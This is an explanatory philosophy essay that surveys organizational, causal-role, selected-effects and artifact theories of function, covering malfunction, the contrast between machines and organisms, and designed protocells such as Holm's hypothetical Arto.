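# Can Designed Artifacts and Software Have Intrinsic Functions? The Answer of Organizational Theories

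## What is an intrinsic function, and how does an organizational theory define it?

The function of a thing is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to everything it happens to do. Biologists talk about functions (kidneys filter blood, flagella propel bacteria), and so do engineers. A corkscrew has its function because somebody designed it to open bottles. Nobody designed kidneys, and philosophers of science have argued for more than half a century about what could give a natural object a function. Organizational theories are one family of answers. On these theories, a part has a function when it helps to maintain a system that in turn maintains the part. This definition does not refer to a designer, to evolution or, strictly speaking, to life. That raises the question of whether a machine or a piece of software could have functions in the way a heart does, or only functions given to it by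 its makers and users.

The heart is the standard example. It pumps blood and makes a noise, but on the ordinary view only the pumping is its function. Unlike the noise, pumping helps explain why hearts exist, a feature philosophers call teleological. Pumping also sets a standard, since a heart fails if it pumps weakly, but not if it pumps well without making a noise. Philosophers call this second feature normative. In this literature, a norm is only a standard by which an activity can succeed or fail, and it carries no moral weight.

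Because of that standard, a theory of function has to allow for malfunction, such as a heart that has the function of pumping but pumps badly, and this is harder than it sounds. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, compares organs with planets. A planet with an unstable orbit is only undergoing the consequences of natural laws, so it has not malfunctioned. If hearts were like that, "the function of the heart is to pump" would mean no more than "the heart pumps".

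A function is derived if an item has it because of the purposes of designers, users or another system. For example, if the European Space Agency used a planet's orbit to direct a spacecraft towards a comet, the orbit would serve the project well or badly, but only by the agency's standard, which would disappear with the project. An intrinsic function rests on the organization of the system the part belongs to, and not on anyone's purposes for that system. Barandiaran, who uses "extrinsic" for derived, classes the functions of artifacts as extrinsic because an artifact loses its function once the surrounding context of design, use and repair is gone. Whether a function is intrinsic or derived depends on whose standard the system fails to meet when it goes wrong. People often confuse this with who made the system or who keeps it going, but facts about making or maintenance don't settle whose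 standard it is without further argument.

### Three theories of function

On the causal-role account, which Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. The heart's function is to pump because pumping contributes to the body's capacity to circulate nutrients. This account fits much of what physiologists do, but it counts far too many effects as functions. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, point out that the small elements of a hurricane also generate a large-scale pattern, yet nobody attributes functions to them. A tree stump can function as a table without having the function of being one, and causal-role theories seem unable to distinguish the two, a familiar complaint that Artiga and Martínez restate in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological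 Account of Function*. Some philosophers tried to solve the problem by counting only effects that tend to enhance survival, but almost any effect would help in some possible situation, so the list of functions is still endless. Carl Craver accepts the looseness and leaves the choice of the relevant capacity to background assumptions outside the theory. His position is coherent, but a function that depends on the investigator's assumptions is hardly intrinsic.

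The selected-effects account, also called etiological, defines a trait's function by its history. It derives from a formula Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s, on which the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others interpreted the "because" in terms of natural selection. Hearts have the function of pumping, not of making noise, because selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping. This view easily accounts for malfunction, since a defective heart still belongs to a kind with the right history. But it also means that an organ's function does not depend on anything about that organ. Artiga and Martínez give the example of Barack Obama's heart, which would have the function of pumping whatever it could or could not actually do. This does not trouble them, but it troubles Mossio and colleagues, because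 an attribution of function then gives no information about the organism in front of us. Barandiaran adds that a newly arisen trait, however much it benefited its bearer, would have no function until selection had acted on it.

The organizational account keeps Wright's loop but places it within the life of a single system. The heart is there because it pumps, since if it stopped, the organism would die and so would the heart. The pumping is also a consequence of the heart's being there. So the pumping explains both why this heart still exists and what it now does for the body, without reference to the organism's ancestors.

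### The three conditions

The definition relies on two technical terms, constraint and organizational closure. A constraint influences a process without being altered by it, at least over the time the process takes. *Organizational normativity and teleology* (Corti, 2023) sets out the usual example in detail. An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out of it unchanged. Over a longer period the enzyme decays and the cell has to build another, using ribosomes and messenger RNA as constraints. The cell makes those too, with the help of other enzymes. Organizational closure is this mutual dependence, in which the parts and the whole maintain each other. Closure in this sense still lets things in and out. A cell takes in food and expels waste, and it would run down without that flow.

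Mossio and colleagues define function as follows. Take a type of trait T, a self-maintaining system S, and the organization O of that system. T has a function if and only if:

1. T contributes to the maintenance of O;
2. O exerts constraints under which S produces and maintains T;
3. S is organizationally differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct, localizable structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

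Under an organizational theory, the heart has an intrinsic function. Its pumping carries nutrients to the cells and waste away from them, and helps keep temperature and acidity steady. The body grows the heart and keeps it alive. The body also produces lungs, kidneys and many other parts, each of which makes a different contribution.

A candle flame has closure on the 2009 definition, but it lacks differentiation. The burning keeps the temperature above the threshold for combustion, vaporizes wax, and sets up convection that draws in oxygen and carries off the spent gases. All of this keeps the burning going, so a large-scale pattern and the small-scale reactions beneath it sustain each other. However, the flame's many kinds of molecule all contribute to one pattern, which does all the maintaining. One cannot pick out a part that the flame has made and that does a job of its own. Having many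 ingredients is therefore not enough for differentiation.

A cell membrane meets the requirement that the flame does not. The cell makes the membrane out of molecules it has assembled, and the membrane keeps the concentrations of substances inside at workable levels. DNA, which the cell also maintains, contributes differently, by serving as a template for proteins that decay quickly and need constant replacement. Mossio and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary chemical soup. A single kind of molecule that catalyses copies of itself has no function, because the soup contributes to its own persistence in only one way. Once some of the molecules begin to produce a second kind, which forms an enclosing skin and keeps the raw materials at a suitable concentration, the catalysts and the skin both have functions. The example involves no selection or designer, and Mossio and colleagues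 do not ask whether the result is alive.

The second condition excludes oxygen and food, which keep an animal going but which the animal does not produce, so they count as useful but not functional. We can ask what oxygen is for in an organism, but its usefulness does not explain why there is any oxygen. In 2011 the same philosophers revised the third condition to require closure explicitly, and they defined closure so that the various structures must make distinct contributions. The flame fails that version too.

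The 2009 paper does not entirely rule out a function for the heart's noise. An organism can often keep itself going in more than one way, and the paper calls each of these ways a regime of self-maintenance. In the most basic regime that keeps a human heart in existence, pumping matters and the noise does not, so pumping is the heart's primary function. But in a more complex regime that includes doctors with stethoscopes, the noise helps with diagnosis, which helps keep the patient alive, so the noise may have a secondary function. Similarly, the primary function of noses is to warm air, and supporting eyeglasses is secondary. The account therefore already allows technical and social arrangements to count as part of what maintains a system, which is relevant to whether machines can have functions.

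Reproductive traits are difficult for organizational theories to explain. Sperm plainly has a function, but it fails the first condition because it does nothing to maintain the animal that makes it. Artiga and Martínez add the example of greylag geese, whose calls stop their young from trying to fly too early but don't benefit the parent. Organizational theorists reply that parent and offspring together form one self-maintaining organization that lasts longer than either. Artiga and Martínez answer that once the system extends across generations, the account becomes an etiological theory, because it explains a trait's function by what the trait did for earlier members of a lineage. They have a point about sperm, but it is less obvious that the same objection applies to the heart, as they think it does, because the heart helps maintain the same body that maintains it.

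### From "it would cease to exist" to "it is supposed to"

The definition identifies which parts have functions but doesn't yet explain why such a part is supposed to do anything. Mossio and colleagues explain this with an argument about conditions of existence, which can be laid out in five steps.

1. A self-maintaining system exists only while certain conditions hold, such as the temperature in a flame or the concentrations in a cell.
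2. The system's own activity helps to keep those conditions up.
3. So whether the system exists depends in part on the effects of its own activity, and the activity matters for the system itself, whatever an observer may think of it.
4. The system must therefore behave in certain ways, since otherwise it would cease to exist. The conditions of its existence are the norms of its activity.
5. In a differentiated system the parts contribute in different ways, so each part has its own share of the standard. The heart is supposed to pump because pumping is its contribution.

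"Cease to exist" is too strong as it stands, because blind people survive and eyes still have a function. The paper's repair is that the particular regime ceases to exist, since someone who loses their sight has to find food and get about in a new way. Steps 1 to 4 also imply that a candle flame has norms of its own, even though none of its parts has a function, because those steps use only closure and a flame has closure. Many readers will find that hard to accept, and it suggests that something has gone wrong before step 5.

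Corti thinks the fault lies in step 4. Rain exists only if the sun warms bodies of water, and the sun even qualifies as a constraint, since it drives the process without being altered by it. Yet nobody infers that the sun ought to warm the water, or that it malfunctions when it fails to. Corti rejects the reply that in an organism the dependence runs both ways, whereas rain does not produce the sun. If A causally depends on B, nothing follows about what B ought to do, and adding that B also causally depends on A only gives us a second causal fact. In his view, closure makes organisms special to describe and explain but not special normatively, because conditions internal to a system are not the same as norms intrinsic to it.

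Corti also offers an explanation of why the argument is so appealing. Phrases like "the system must do this in order to exist" come from how we talk about human action, where intentions and standards are already present, and most of us feel that the existence of a living thing matters in a way that the existence of rain does not. The theory itself includes neither those intentions and standards nor that sense of mattering. Corti interprets a well-known counterexample from Justin Garson in the same way. Panic attacks can form a closed and differentiated pattern whose parts keep the disorder going, but it is very strange to say that those parts ought to bring on more attacks. Garson takes this to show that the theory attributes functions too freely, while Corti sees it as another case of drawing an "ought" from a causal loop that does not contain one.

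The best available reply comes from Barandiaran's argument against a different idea, that norms operate inside an organism like a mechanism. He treats norms as conditions of possibility, in a sense that goes back to Kant. They are the ways of working together without which there would be no system to describe. A part's actual fulfillment of its function has causal effects, but the norm itself does not. When we come across a living animal, its parts must already have been meeting the norm, or we would not have come across it. On this reading, step 4 states a standard that comes with identifying something as this self-maintaining system, so it does not derive an "ought" from a cause.

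This reply only partly answers the objection, because rain has conditions of possibility too. To exclude the sun, the reply must rely on the fact that a heart is part of the thing whose existence is in question and perishes with it, a descriptive difference Corti has already granted. The reply does establish a measure, fixed by the system rather than the observer, by which a part can do better or worse. That is enough for the organizational account to have its norms if "supposed to" means only falling on the right side of that measure, but the objection stands if it means an "ought" with some authority behind it. Corti leaves open some responses. One could stipulate that contributions to closure count as norms and defend this by how much it explains, which is close to the modest reading above. One could also add a premise that the existence of such systems is good, at some risk to the claim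 that the theory uses only natural facts, or try to develop the idea of inner teleology further.

The objection applies equally to animals and machines, because it concerns the step from causal dependence to norms, whether the dependence is among organs or manufactured parts. If that step fails, the organization of a body does not give a heart anything it is supposed to do, and the same holds for the parts of a machine that meets all three conditions. Selected-effects theories do not avoid the objection, because selection is also a causal process and Corti applies the same reasoning to it. Of the possible repairs, a stipulation would cover anything that meets the conditions, while a premise about value might cover only living things. In that case, the premise about value would exclude machines, rather than anything about their organization.

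### What counts as going wrong

On the 2009 account, a dysfunctional trait meets the second and third conditions but fails the first. The body makes and keeps it, but it does not make its contribution. By the definition, though, a trait that fails the first condition has no function, so it seems that it cannot be dysfunctional. The account avoids this problem because T stands for a type. Hearts have the function in a class of systems with a certain regime, and an individual heart fails by comparison with what hearts do in that class. This comparison works for human hearts, but it would be harder to apply to a system that was the only one of its kind.

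Saborido, Moreno and Mossio later developed a more elaborate theory of malfunction, which Barandiaran calls the dual-order approach. Their example is a coronary artery. When the body is in danger, the nervous system shifts it from a regime of rest to a regime of stress, and the heart pumps more blood. A stiff artery that cannot widen enough still meets the first order of norms, since it carries enough blood for the body at rest. It malfunctions because it does not meet a second order of norms, which comes from regulation.

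Barandiaran objects that this leaves out ordinary cases of malfunction, such as an artery that has narrowed enough to harm the body at rest. It also leaves out a nervous system that never triggers the stress response, unless there is a still higher regulator whose signals it fails to follow. He traces the difficulty to the assumption that having a function is all or nothing. On that assumption, a part that works badly is still functional, and a second set of norms is needed to explain what is wrong with it.

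Barandiaran's alternative makes function a matter of degree. He illustrates it with a model of a very simple cell that has two quantities, the food supply F and the concentration A of a substance central to the cell's metabolism. When F is below about 4, in the model's units, A sinks to zero from any starting level and the cell dies. Above that, A can also settle at a second level that keeps the cell alive, although a cell that starts with too little A will still die. The possible states fall into three regions. In the viable region, the cell survives if nothing changes. In the precarious region, it is alive but will die unless F rises, and in the terminal region, it is alive but no amount of food will save it. Each point in the precarious region has a smallest steady rate of increase in F that would save the cell, and Barandiaran calls the map of these rates the normative field. A cell near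 starvation has to increase its intake faster than one with large reserves.

Whatever controls the food supply functions properly when it pushes F in the direction the field requires, and fast enough. It is subfunctional if it pushes in the right direction but too slowly, malfunctional if it pushes in the wrong direction or at random, and nonfunctional if it does nothing when the cell needs it to act. A body's temperature control can fail in these three ways by warming a cold body too slowly, cooling it further, or not responding.

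This method handles both the narrowed artery and the silent nervous system, and it needs no reference class and no history. Identifying the faulty part is harder. If too little food gets into a bacterium, the channels in the membrane may be at fault, or the bacterium may be swimming badly. Barandiaran proposes to vary each part within the range it could realistically manage and see which change fixes the problem. Compensation can also hide a fault. When one kidney is damaged, the other may filter enough blood for both, but the extra work scars the second kidney over time. Barandiaran takes this scarring as evidence that the damaged kidney is dysfunctional even while the blood is clean. He grants that nobody may ever map the full field for a real organism, and the worked cases so far are simplified models. The method also does not settle the dispute about step 4, because it assumes that the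 standard for a part is what would keep the system from disintegrating and measures only how far the part falls short of it.

### What the 2009 paper left open

Mossio and colleagues expected their account to extend to artifacts, giving a single theory for artifacts and living things, but they put artifacts off because the case would need a detailed examination. In a note, they suggest a possible criterion for distinguishing the two, without arguing for it. The organization of a living thing both produces and maintains its organs, whereas an artifact is produced by a self-maintaining organization but does not then depend on it for upkeep. If that is right, the typical artifact meets only half of the second condition.

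"An Organizational Account of Biological Functions" also leaves open whether every closed and differentiated system is alive. It allows that parts of non-living systems might have functions, but reports that all the cases known in 2009 were living. The three conditions do not refer to what a system is made of or who built it. They also do not require independence from the environment. According to another note in the paper, a system maintains itself only relative to an environment that supplies what it needs, so if relying on outside energy disqualified a machine, it would disqualify animals too. Barandiaran counts the functions of artifacts as extrinsic, but he adds in a note that the line may blur, because artifacts might have intrinsic functions within a wider form of life made up of people and their technology, though he does not pursue the idea.

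## Where do ordinary artifacts get their functions?

A car's fuel pump delivers fuel from the tank to the engine. Nobody doubts that this is its function, or that a pump that delivers too little fuel is defective. It is less clear whether the function comes from the organization of the car, the way a heart's function comes from the organization of the body.

The two cases differ because the car neither produces nor maintains its pump, and organizational theories require a system to do both for the part that has the function. A supplier builds the pump, a factory fits it, and a mechanic replaces it when it wears out. The cases look alike because the pump keeps the engine running and, in most modern cars, the engine drives an alternator that supplies the pump with electricity, but this loop only keeps the pump in operation. It is also doubtful whether the pump contributes to the car's maintenance,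 because a running engine wears the car out, and a car that sits in a dry garage can outlast one driven every day.

The car has many distinct parts with distinct jobs, but the 2009 definition of differentiation also requires the system to have produced those parts. Artiga (2011), in *Re-Organizing Organizational Accounts of Function*, drops that requirement because it repeats the production condition, so the car counts as differentiated on his version. The pump still fails the production condition unless we count the people who make and repair it as part of the system.

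So the pump's function has to come from outside the car. *Organisms ≠ Machines* (Nicholson 2013) quotes Peter McLaughlin's comparison of an elephant's heart with the pump in his air conditioner. The heart's pumping is good for the elephant, while the air conditioner's pump circulates coolant, which helps the machine perform, and that is good for McLaughlin or whoever else designed, made or bought it. In the same way, the fuel pump serves the engine, the engine serves the car, and the car serves the driver. Philosophers disagree about whether the pump gets its function from what people intend, what they have copied, or what helps them reach their goals.

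### Intentions, copies and goals

On the simplest view, an item has a function if somebody designs, makes or uses it intending it to do a certain job. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas add that a designer works out a use plan along with the object, a series of actions by which a user can reach some goal with it. On their view, the object's function is the capacity that is supposed to make the plan work. They also require some evidence that the object could do the job, so wanting a tea bag to dig holes isn't enough to give it that function.

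Artiga (2016), in *New Perspectives on Artifactual and Biological Functions*, doubts that this last requirement can apply to all artifacts, because nobody can specify what physical structure would support an amulet's function of bringing luck. Vaccari (2011) makes a more basic objection, that the research programme to which Houkes and Vermaas belonged mainly concerns when people are justified in ascribing functions. A mechanic may be justified in believing that a part is a fuel pump and still be wrong, so a theory of justified belief does not by itself explain what makes something a fuel pump.

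Explaining functions by intentions also seems to give artifacts both too many functions and too few. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga (2023) imagines deciding from his living room that the Eiffel Tower is a huge bird's nest. His decision does not give the tower a new function, so he requires the person with the intention to have some control over the object. Conversely, a totem pole may have the function of strengthening a group's identity although nobody in the group intended it to.

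Copying theories can explain the totem pole. They apply the selected-effects account to artifacts, as Ruth Millikan and Beth Preston have done in different ways. On these theories, an item's function is what earlier items of its kind did that led people to make more of them. Factories go on building fuel pumps because earlier ones delivered fuel, and a community may go on carving totem poles because the poles hold it together, whether or not anyone realizes this. The analogy with natural selection is loose, because people copy pumps rather than pumps reproducing, and because competition between variants matters less than in biology. Artiga points out that his umbrella would have the same function even if no other type of umbrella had ever existed.

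Corey Maley and Piccinini proposed a third kind of theory in 2017, on which functions are regular contributions to the goals of organisms. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, list four biological goals: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. The contribution has to be regular because lucky accidents would otherwise count. In their example, a headache sends someone out to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys the office, but saving people from bombs is not a function of headaches. A corkscrew does little for anyone's survival, so to cover artifacts the theory must also count other goals that people happen to have, as the 2017 version does. On this theory, the heart and the fuel pump both have functions because they serve an organism, though the pump lies outside the organism it serves.

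### A prototype, a screwdriver and a defective copy

Most philosophers would say that a prototype fuel pump, built to a new design, has a function even before it pumps any fuel. Intention theories easily account for this. On a simple copying theory, the prototype has no function because there are no earlier items for it to copy. Preston accepts this result, arguing that no theory can satisfy every intuition about artifacts. Millikan avoids it by letting a new artifact take its function from its maker's intention, which on her theory has a function of its own that goes back to natural selection. But then the intention explains the prototype's function, and copying plays no direct part.

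Dong and Piccinini see it as an advantage of their theory that a newly invented gadget can have a function before any selection has taken place. This is right for a gadget that works, but a prototype pump that fails has not contributed to anyone's goals, and neither has any other pump of its type. They could explain its function by appealing to the engineer's goal in building it, but that would turn the theory into an intention theory for this case. Things that cannot work raise the same difficulty. The nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, is supposed to protect people from the evil eye, which does not exist. Preston's more ordinary example is the bug zapper, which some evidence suggests may increase the number of mosquitoes nearby.

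A screwdriver used to open a paint tin is the reverse case, because it does the job well but opening tins doesn't seem to be its function. Artiga distinguishes having a function from functioning as something, as when a cup holds pencils. A simple intention theory can't explain this difference, since the painter intends to open the tin and has full control of the screwdriver. Houkes and Vermaas can explain it better, because the painter is improvising and not following the plan that came with the tool. Copying theories draw the distinction most clearly. Manufacturers make screwdrivers because they drive screws, and would go on making them if nobody ever opened a tin with one. If sales to painters began to keep a certain model in production, opening tins would become one of its functions, which seems correct. Goal-contribution theories have more trouble with the distinction, because screwdrivers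 open tins quite regularly and help people when they do. In *Artifactual Functions*, Toyoshima, Barton and Koslicki argue that the term "artifactual function" covers at least two kinds of thing, one tied to what makers newly intend and the other to use.

There is less disagreement about a defective copy, such as a fuel pump that leaves the factory with a cracked housing. Its function is to deliver fuel because its makers intended it to, because it copies pumps that delivered fuel, or because pumps of its type regularly help people drive. Each explanation relies on something besides the pump's own performance. Organizational theories also rely on something besides the individual part's performance when they assign functions to types of part. Artiga objects that the function of the carburetor in his car would then depend on what carburetors do in other people's cars. This is harmless for a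 carburetor, because nobody expected its function to depend on that one carburetor alone. It is more of a problem for a heart, because organizational theorists wanted a heart's function to depend on the organism it belongs to.

Artiga's own 2023 theory combines intention and copying. A clear case of artifact function meets two conditions: people have reproduced items of that type partly because they performed the function, and somebody with control over the item designs, makes or uses it for that purpose. An item that meets only one has a marginal function. Hammers meet both. The prototype and the tin-opening screwdriver meet only the intention condition, and the totem pole meets only the copying condition. Artiga's reason for calling these cases marginal is that we can infer a lot about an umbrella's shape from knowing that it keeps off rain, but almost nothing about how an amulet is built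 from knowing that it wards off the evil eye.

The combined theory handles all three test cases, but it makes function partly a matter of degree. It also makes every artifact function depend on people, since even copying needs somebody to do it. The functions of ordinary tools depend on people under the other theories too, so the fuel pump's function is derived whichever theory we choose.

### Nicholson's contrast between organisms and machines

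Nicholson thinks that the fuel pump is typical and that organisms and machines differ in kind. Both work towards ends, but a machine serves the ends of its maker or user, while an organism acts on its own behalf, ultimately only to maintain its own organization. It follows that a whole machine, such as a car, can have a function, but a whole organism, such as an elephant, cannot. The parts of both can have functions, as the elephant's heart does.

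Machines and organisms also differ in how their parts relate to the whole. A manufacturer assembles a machine from parts that existed before it and that keep their properties outside it, and the size and shape of those parts determine the size and shape of the machine. An organism grows its own parts, and the whole influences what they are like. Nicholson cites experiments from the 1940s on newts with abnormal numbers of chromosome sets. Newts with five sets had larger but fewer cells than normal newts, and their kidney ducts were still the usual size. One to three cells stretched around each duct, instead of the usual three to five.

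For functions, the most important difference between machines and organisms is where their norms come from. According to Nicholson, a machine's makers and users decide when it is malfunctioning, whereas an organism must meet its own norms or cease to exist. The claim about organisms relies on inferring norms from conditions of existence, which Corti disputes, so it is less secure than the claim about machines.

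Human use does not turn an organism into a machine. Nicholson allows that farmers who domesticate animals give them functions they would not otherwise have. An ox that pulls a plough has a function for the farmer, but its heart still serves the ox, so the same thing can be subject to two standards, only one of which comes from its user.

Nicholson's contrast explains why the functions of familiar machines are derived, but it doesn't show that every artifact must be like them. The features he lists for machines usually occur together, as when people both build and repair cars, but they don't have to. He also says that artificial origin matters less than the other differences, and that an engineered system that maintained itself would have its own norms. His contrast is therefore between two kinds of organization, and nearly everything people have manufactured so far is organized like a machine.

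### Do derived functions depend on intrinsic ones?

In *Teleology and mechanism*, Gambarotto (2023) defends a stronger claim, developed from Hegel, that extrinsic functions must ultimately rest on intrinsic ones. The fuel pump is for running the engine, the engine is for moving the car, and the car is for getting somebody to work. Each item has its function only because of the next one. McLaughlin observed that such a series has no natural end and stops only where the analyst loses interest.

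With artifacts, the series normally stops at a person. A washing machine exists because it cleans clothes and people want clean clothes, so its effects help to explain its existence, just as a heart's do. But they do so through the owner. Gambarotto accepts this account of washing machines but objects that it takes the owner's purposes for granted, and that explaining those purposes by another designer or user would only extend the series. He thinks the series ends properly with a system whose effects explain its existence within its own boundaries, because it establishes the conditions of its own existence, as an organism does.

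A defender of selected effects will answer that people have purposes because natural selection, which has no designer, shaped their brains. Gambarotto replies that selection is also a loop that extends beyond the individual organism, and that it presupposes organisms already struggling to survive. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) similarly argue that because selection is an alternative to an intelligent designer, it explains extrinsic purposes in natural terms but does not explain intrinsic ones.

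This reply is not convincing as it stands. Selection has no purposes from which an organism's functions could derive, so selected functions are extrinsic only if "extrinsic" covers everything that originates outside the individual. If an extrinsic function must depend on somebody's purposes, selection does end the series. A selectionist can also deny that selection needs purposive organisms to get started. It may need only things that copy themselves with variations, some of which do better than others.

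Furthermore, even if the user is an organism, it doesn't follow that the user's purposes serve self-maintenance. A cigarette lighter has the function of lighting cigarettes, which does nothing to maintain the smoker. The lighter gets this function from what the smoker wants, and people want many things that do not help keep them alive. Gambarotto would need to show that wants of every kind depend in some way on self-maintenance, and the regress alone doesn't establish that. The regress gives us good reason to think that not every purpose can be derived from another, but it leaves open which beings have purposes of their own, and an artifact could in principle be one of them.

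### The case against a sharp divide

Artiga argues that there is no sharp distinction between biological and artifact functions. Functions play much the same role in both domains. A laptop fan cools the computer and also hums, but only the cooling is its function. Like a heart, the fan can malfunction, and its function helps explain why it exists. Some cases also fall between the two domains. People have directed the evolution of roses for centuries, so it is hard to say whether a rose's functions are biological or artificial.

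If the line between artifacts and organisms is not sharp, one theory of function might cover both. Organizational theorists hoped that theirs would, and Artiga (2011) tested this by repeatedly revising their definition to give it the best chance. He concluded that it fails, mainly because it has trouble accounting for malfunction, and that we will probably have to accept two definitions of function. His 2023 theory covers only artifacts. He leaves open whether a wider theory is possible but doubts it, because artifacts, apparently unlike biological traits, can have functions that nothing of their kind has ever performed. Mizoguchi, Kitamura and Borgo are more optimistic in *A unifying definition for artifact and biological functions* (2016). They distinguish functions that depend on a design or a user from functions that depend on a system, and claim that the system-dependent notion applies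 to both organs and artifacts.

Even if a single theory explained the functions of both organisms and artifacts, intrinsic functions would still differ from derived ones. Hearts and fuel pumps could have functions in the same sense but be judged by the standards of different systems. In many double roses, for example, extra petals have replaced some of the stamens, the parts that make pollen. This makes the flower better by the gardener's standard but worse at reproduction, so we can tell the two standards apart even though both breeding and natural selection shaped the rose.

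### What kind of function a derived function is

A derived function can be objective even though it depends on minds. The function of a stone point depends on facts about what people did with such points and why they kept making them. Archaeologists can therefore be wrong about the function, and a museum visitor cannot change it by looking at the point differently.

A derived function can also explain why an item exists, sometimes more directly than a biological function can. One of Artiga's objections to organizational theories is that a deaf person's body goes on maintaining the ears although they no longer hear, so what ears do doesn't seem to explain why the body keeps them. People, by contrast, replace fuel pumps that stop delivering fuel, and they don't put them in electric cars. Some derived functions explain less, because people also use objects they find. If somebody uses a hollow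 stone as a mortar, its function may explain why it is in the kitchen, but not why the stone exists or has that shape.

A derived function does not provide a standard that belongs to the item or to the machine around it. For example, the front of a modern car has a crumple zone, which collapses in a collision and absorbs some of the energy. If it stayed rigid, the car might be less damaged, but the crumple zone would have failed, because it is judged by the safety of the people inside.

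## Does being designed rule out functions of one's own? The case of synthetic organisms

Organizational theorists count a candle flame as a system that maintains itself, even though almost every candle flame comes from a candle that people made and lit for light. A flame started by lightning would keep itself going in the same way, so what a flame depends on now is a separate matter from how it began.

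We can ask how a system came to exist and what the present norms of its parts rest on. For a fuel pump, both answers involve people. Synthetic organisms are a test case for whether anything designed must take its norms from its designer, because people design them, at least in part, but they also feed, grow and copy themselves.

### What the three conditions leave out

None of the three conditions concerns how the system started. Someone could check all of them by watching the system for long enough, without learning whether it came from a parent or a laboratory. Mossio and colleagues expect that in many cases a trait's primary function will also be a selected effect, but they regard the history of selection as irrelevant to whether it is a function. The two accounts differ on traits that help to keep their bearer going but have no history of selection, and on traits that selection once favoured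 but that now do nothing.

The second condition, that the system produces and maintains the part, does concern the origin of the part, though not the origin of the system. Suppose chemists enclose a working metabolism in a membrane they have made. At first the cell has not produced any of its membrane, so on a strict reading the membrane has no function until the cell has replaced some of it. The strict reading also causes trouble for ordinary bacteria, since a newly divided bacterium has a membrane that its parent largely built. It seems more sensible to read the condition as requiring the system to maintain and renew the part, whoever supplied the first copy.

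Organizational theorists could also say that the bacterium's parts have functions from the start by treating parent and offspring as one organization, as Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) do in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*. That would not work for the chemists' cell, whose membrane would gain its function only as the cell renewed it. But the membrane would still gain that function through the cell's own activity, and the designers could neither grant nor withhold it.

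### Arto's damaged membrane

The philosopher Sune Holm invented a case that separates the two questions. In it, researchers have built Arto, a protocell (a very simple cell), without using material from existing life. Arto has a membrane, a network of chemical reactions that turns raw materials into energy and growth, and a genome that controls those reactions and lets Arto reproduce. It can live in a petri dish, and nobody has programmed it to do a job. The membrane lets in only certain kinds of matter, and Arto uses some of it to repair and extend the membrane.

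Then something damages the membrane, and it no longer controls the flow well enough for Arto to survive. If functions come only from natural selection, nothing has malfunctioned. Arto has no ancestors that survived because their membranes filtered matter, so filtering was never the membrane's function, even though Arto is dying without it. On the same view, a yeast cell with similar damage would have a malfunctioning membrane.

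On the organizational account, both membranes have malfunctioned. Arto's membrane filtered matter, which kept the reactions going, and the reactions rebuilt the membrane, while the genome contributed in a different way. If norms can be derived from a yeast cell's conditions of existence, they can also be derived from Arto's. Arto can also reproduce, so there can be a class of similar cells to compare it with, which the 2009 treatment of dysfunction requires.

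Holm (2013), in *Organism and Artifact?*, uses the term "Paley organism" for a living thing that was intelligently designed and neither evolved nor arose by chance. The term refers to William Paley, the theologian who argued in 1802 that anyone who found a watch on a heath would infer a watchmaker. Holm argues that the selected-effects account cannot adequately explain the functions of a Paley organism's parts and that an organizational account can.

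### Holm and Basl on interests

Holm's purpose was partly ethical. Biocentrists believe that all living things matter morally, including those that feel nothing, because they have interests of their own. A biocentrist has to explain why a tree has an interest in sunlight but a thermostat has no interest in being repaired. Gary Varner answered that an organism has an interest in whatever helps its parts perform their biological functions, and that only natural selection gives parts such functions. On this view Arto has no interests, a consequence Varner accepted. Holm proposed instead that an organism has an interest in whatever contributes to its self-maintenance.

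John Basl replies in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* that Arto gives us no reason to abandon the selected-effects theory, because natural selection is only one kind of selection. Arto's designers chose a membrane that filters, so filtering is its function and the damage is a malfunction. This is a good reply to the case as Holm tells it, since Arto is a counterexample only to the version of the theory that limits selection to natural selection.

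The reply does not cover a cell exactly like Arto that formed by chance, since nobody selected its parts. Basl accepts that such a cell would have no functions. If he threw some gears over his shoulder and they happened to form a working clock, he thinks it would not be for telling the time, and failing to wind it would frustrate no purpose. He adds that a dog that appeared by chance could still suffer, so torturing it would be unacceptable even if its organs had no functions.

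The clock example is convincing, but it does not count against Holm. A clock does not make or repair its gears, so the organizational account also implies that the gears of a chance clock have no intrinsic function. The accounts disagree only about chance systems that maintain themselves. For these systems, Basl can appeal to Karen Neander's example of winged lions that spring into existence. She argues that we could not tell what their wings were for without knowing their history. An organizational theorist would ask whether the wings now help the lions stay alive and, if not, would conclude that the wings had no function yet. That seems at least as reasonable as waiting until the lions have a history.

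Basl thinks that artifacts have interests, as organisms do, although he allows that there may be good reasons to discount the interests of artifacts. Holm holds that organisms have interests and artifacts do not, but he limits this claim to past and present artifacts. He grants that highly complex robots might one day maintain themselves, and that the contrast would then no longer hold. His definition also gives interests to candle flames and hurricanes, because they maintain themselves. He could have excluded them by requiring organizational differentiation, but he accepts the result because an interest of this kind need not matter morally.

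Accepting it makes his theory of function easier to defend and biocentrism harder. If a flame has interests that give nobody a reason to keep it burning, then having such interests is not enough to make a thing matter, and the biocentrist still has to explain why a tree's interests count. The organizational account of functions avoids this problem because its norms are only standards of functioning. Arto's membrane can fail by Arto's standard whether or not anyone ought to care about Arto.

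### Do synthetic organisms have a selection history after all?

In *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology*, Kingma rejects Holm and Basl's shared assumption that an organism built from scratch would have no biological selection history. She imagines a team that builds a fluorescent protocell on its first attempt. The team would still have followed a published recipe for an earlier protocell, which would itself have come from long trial and error. The new organism therefore has predecessors, some of which engineers copied and others they discarded.

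This history might not count as biological because people do the selecting. Kingma answers that people are part of nature, and that a Holstein cow's enormous milk yield attracts human help much as nectar attracts bees. Another possible objection is that protocells of this kind do not produce their successors, because the information passes through papers and human minds. Kingma compares them to seedless watermelons, which cannot reproduce and whose parent plants are not seedless. Growers keep crossing the parent lines to make more because people liked the earlier ones. Soldier ants also inherit their traits from a queen who lacks them. If soldier ants have biological functions, she argues, such functions cannot require direct descent.

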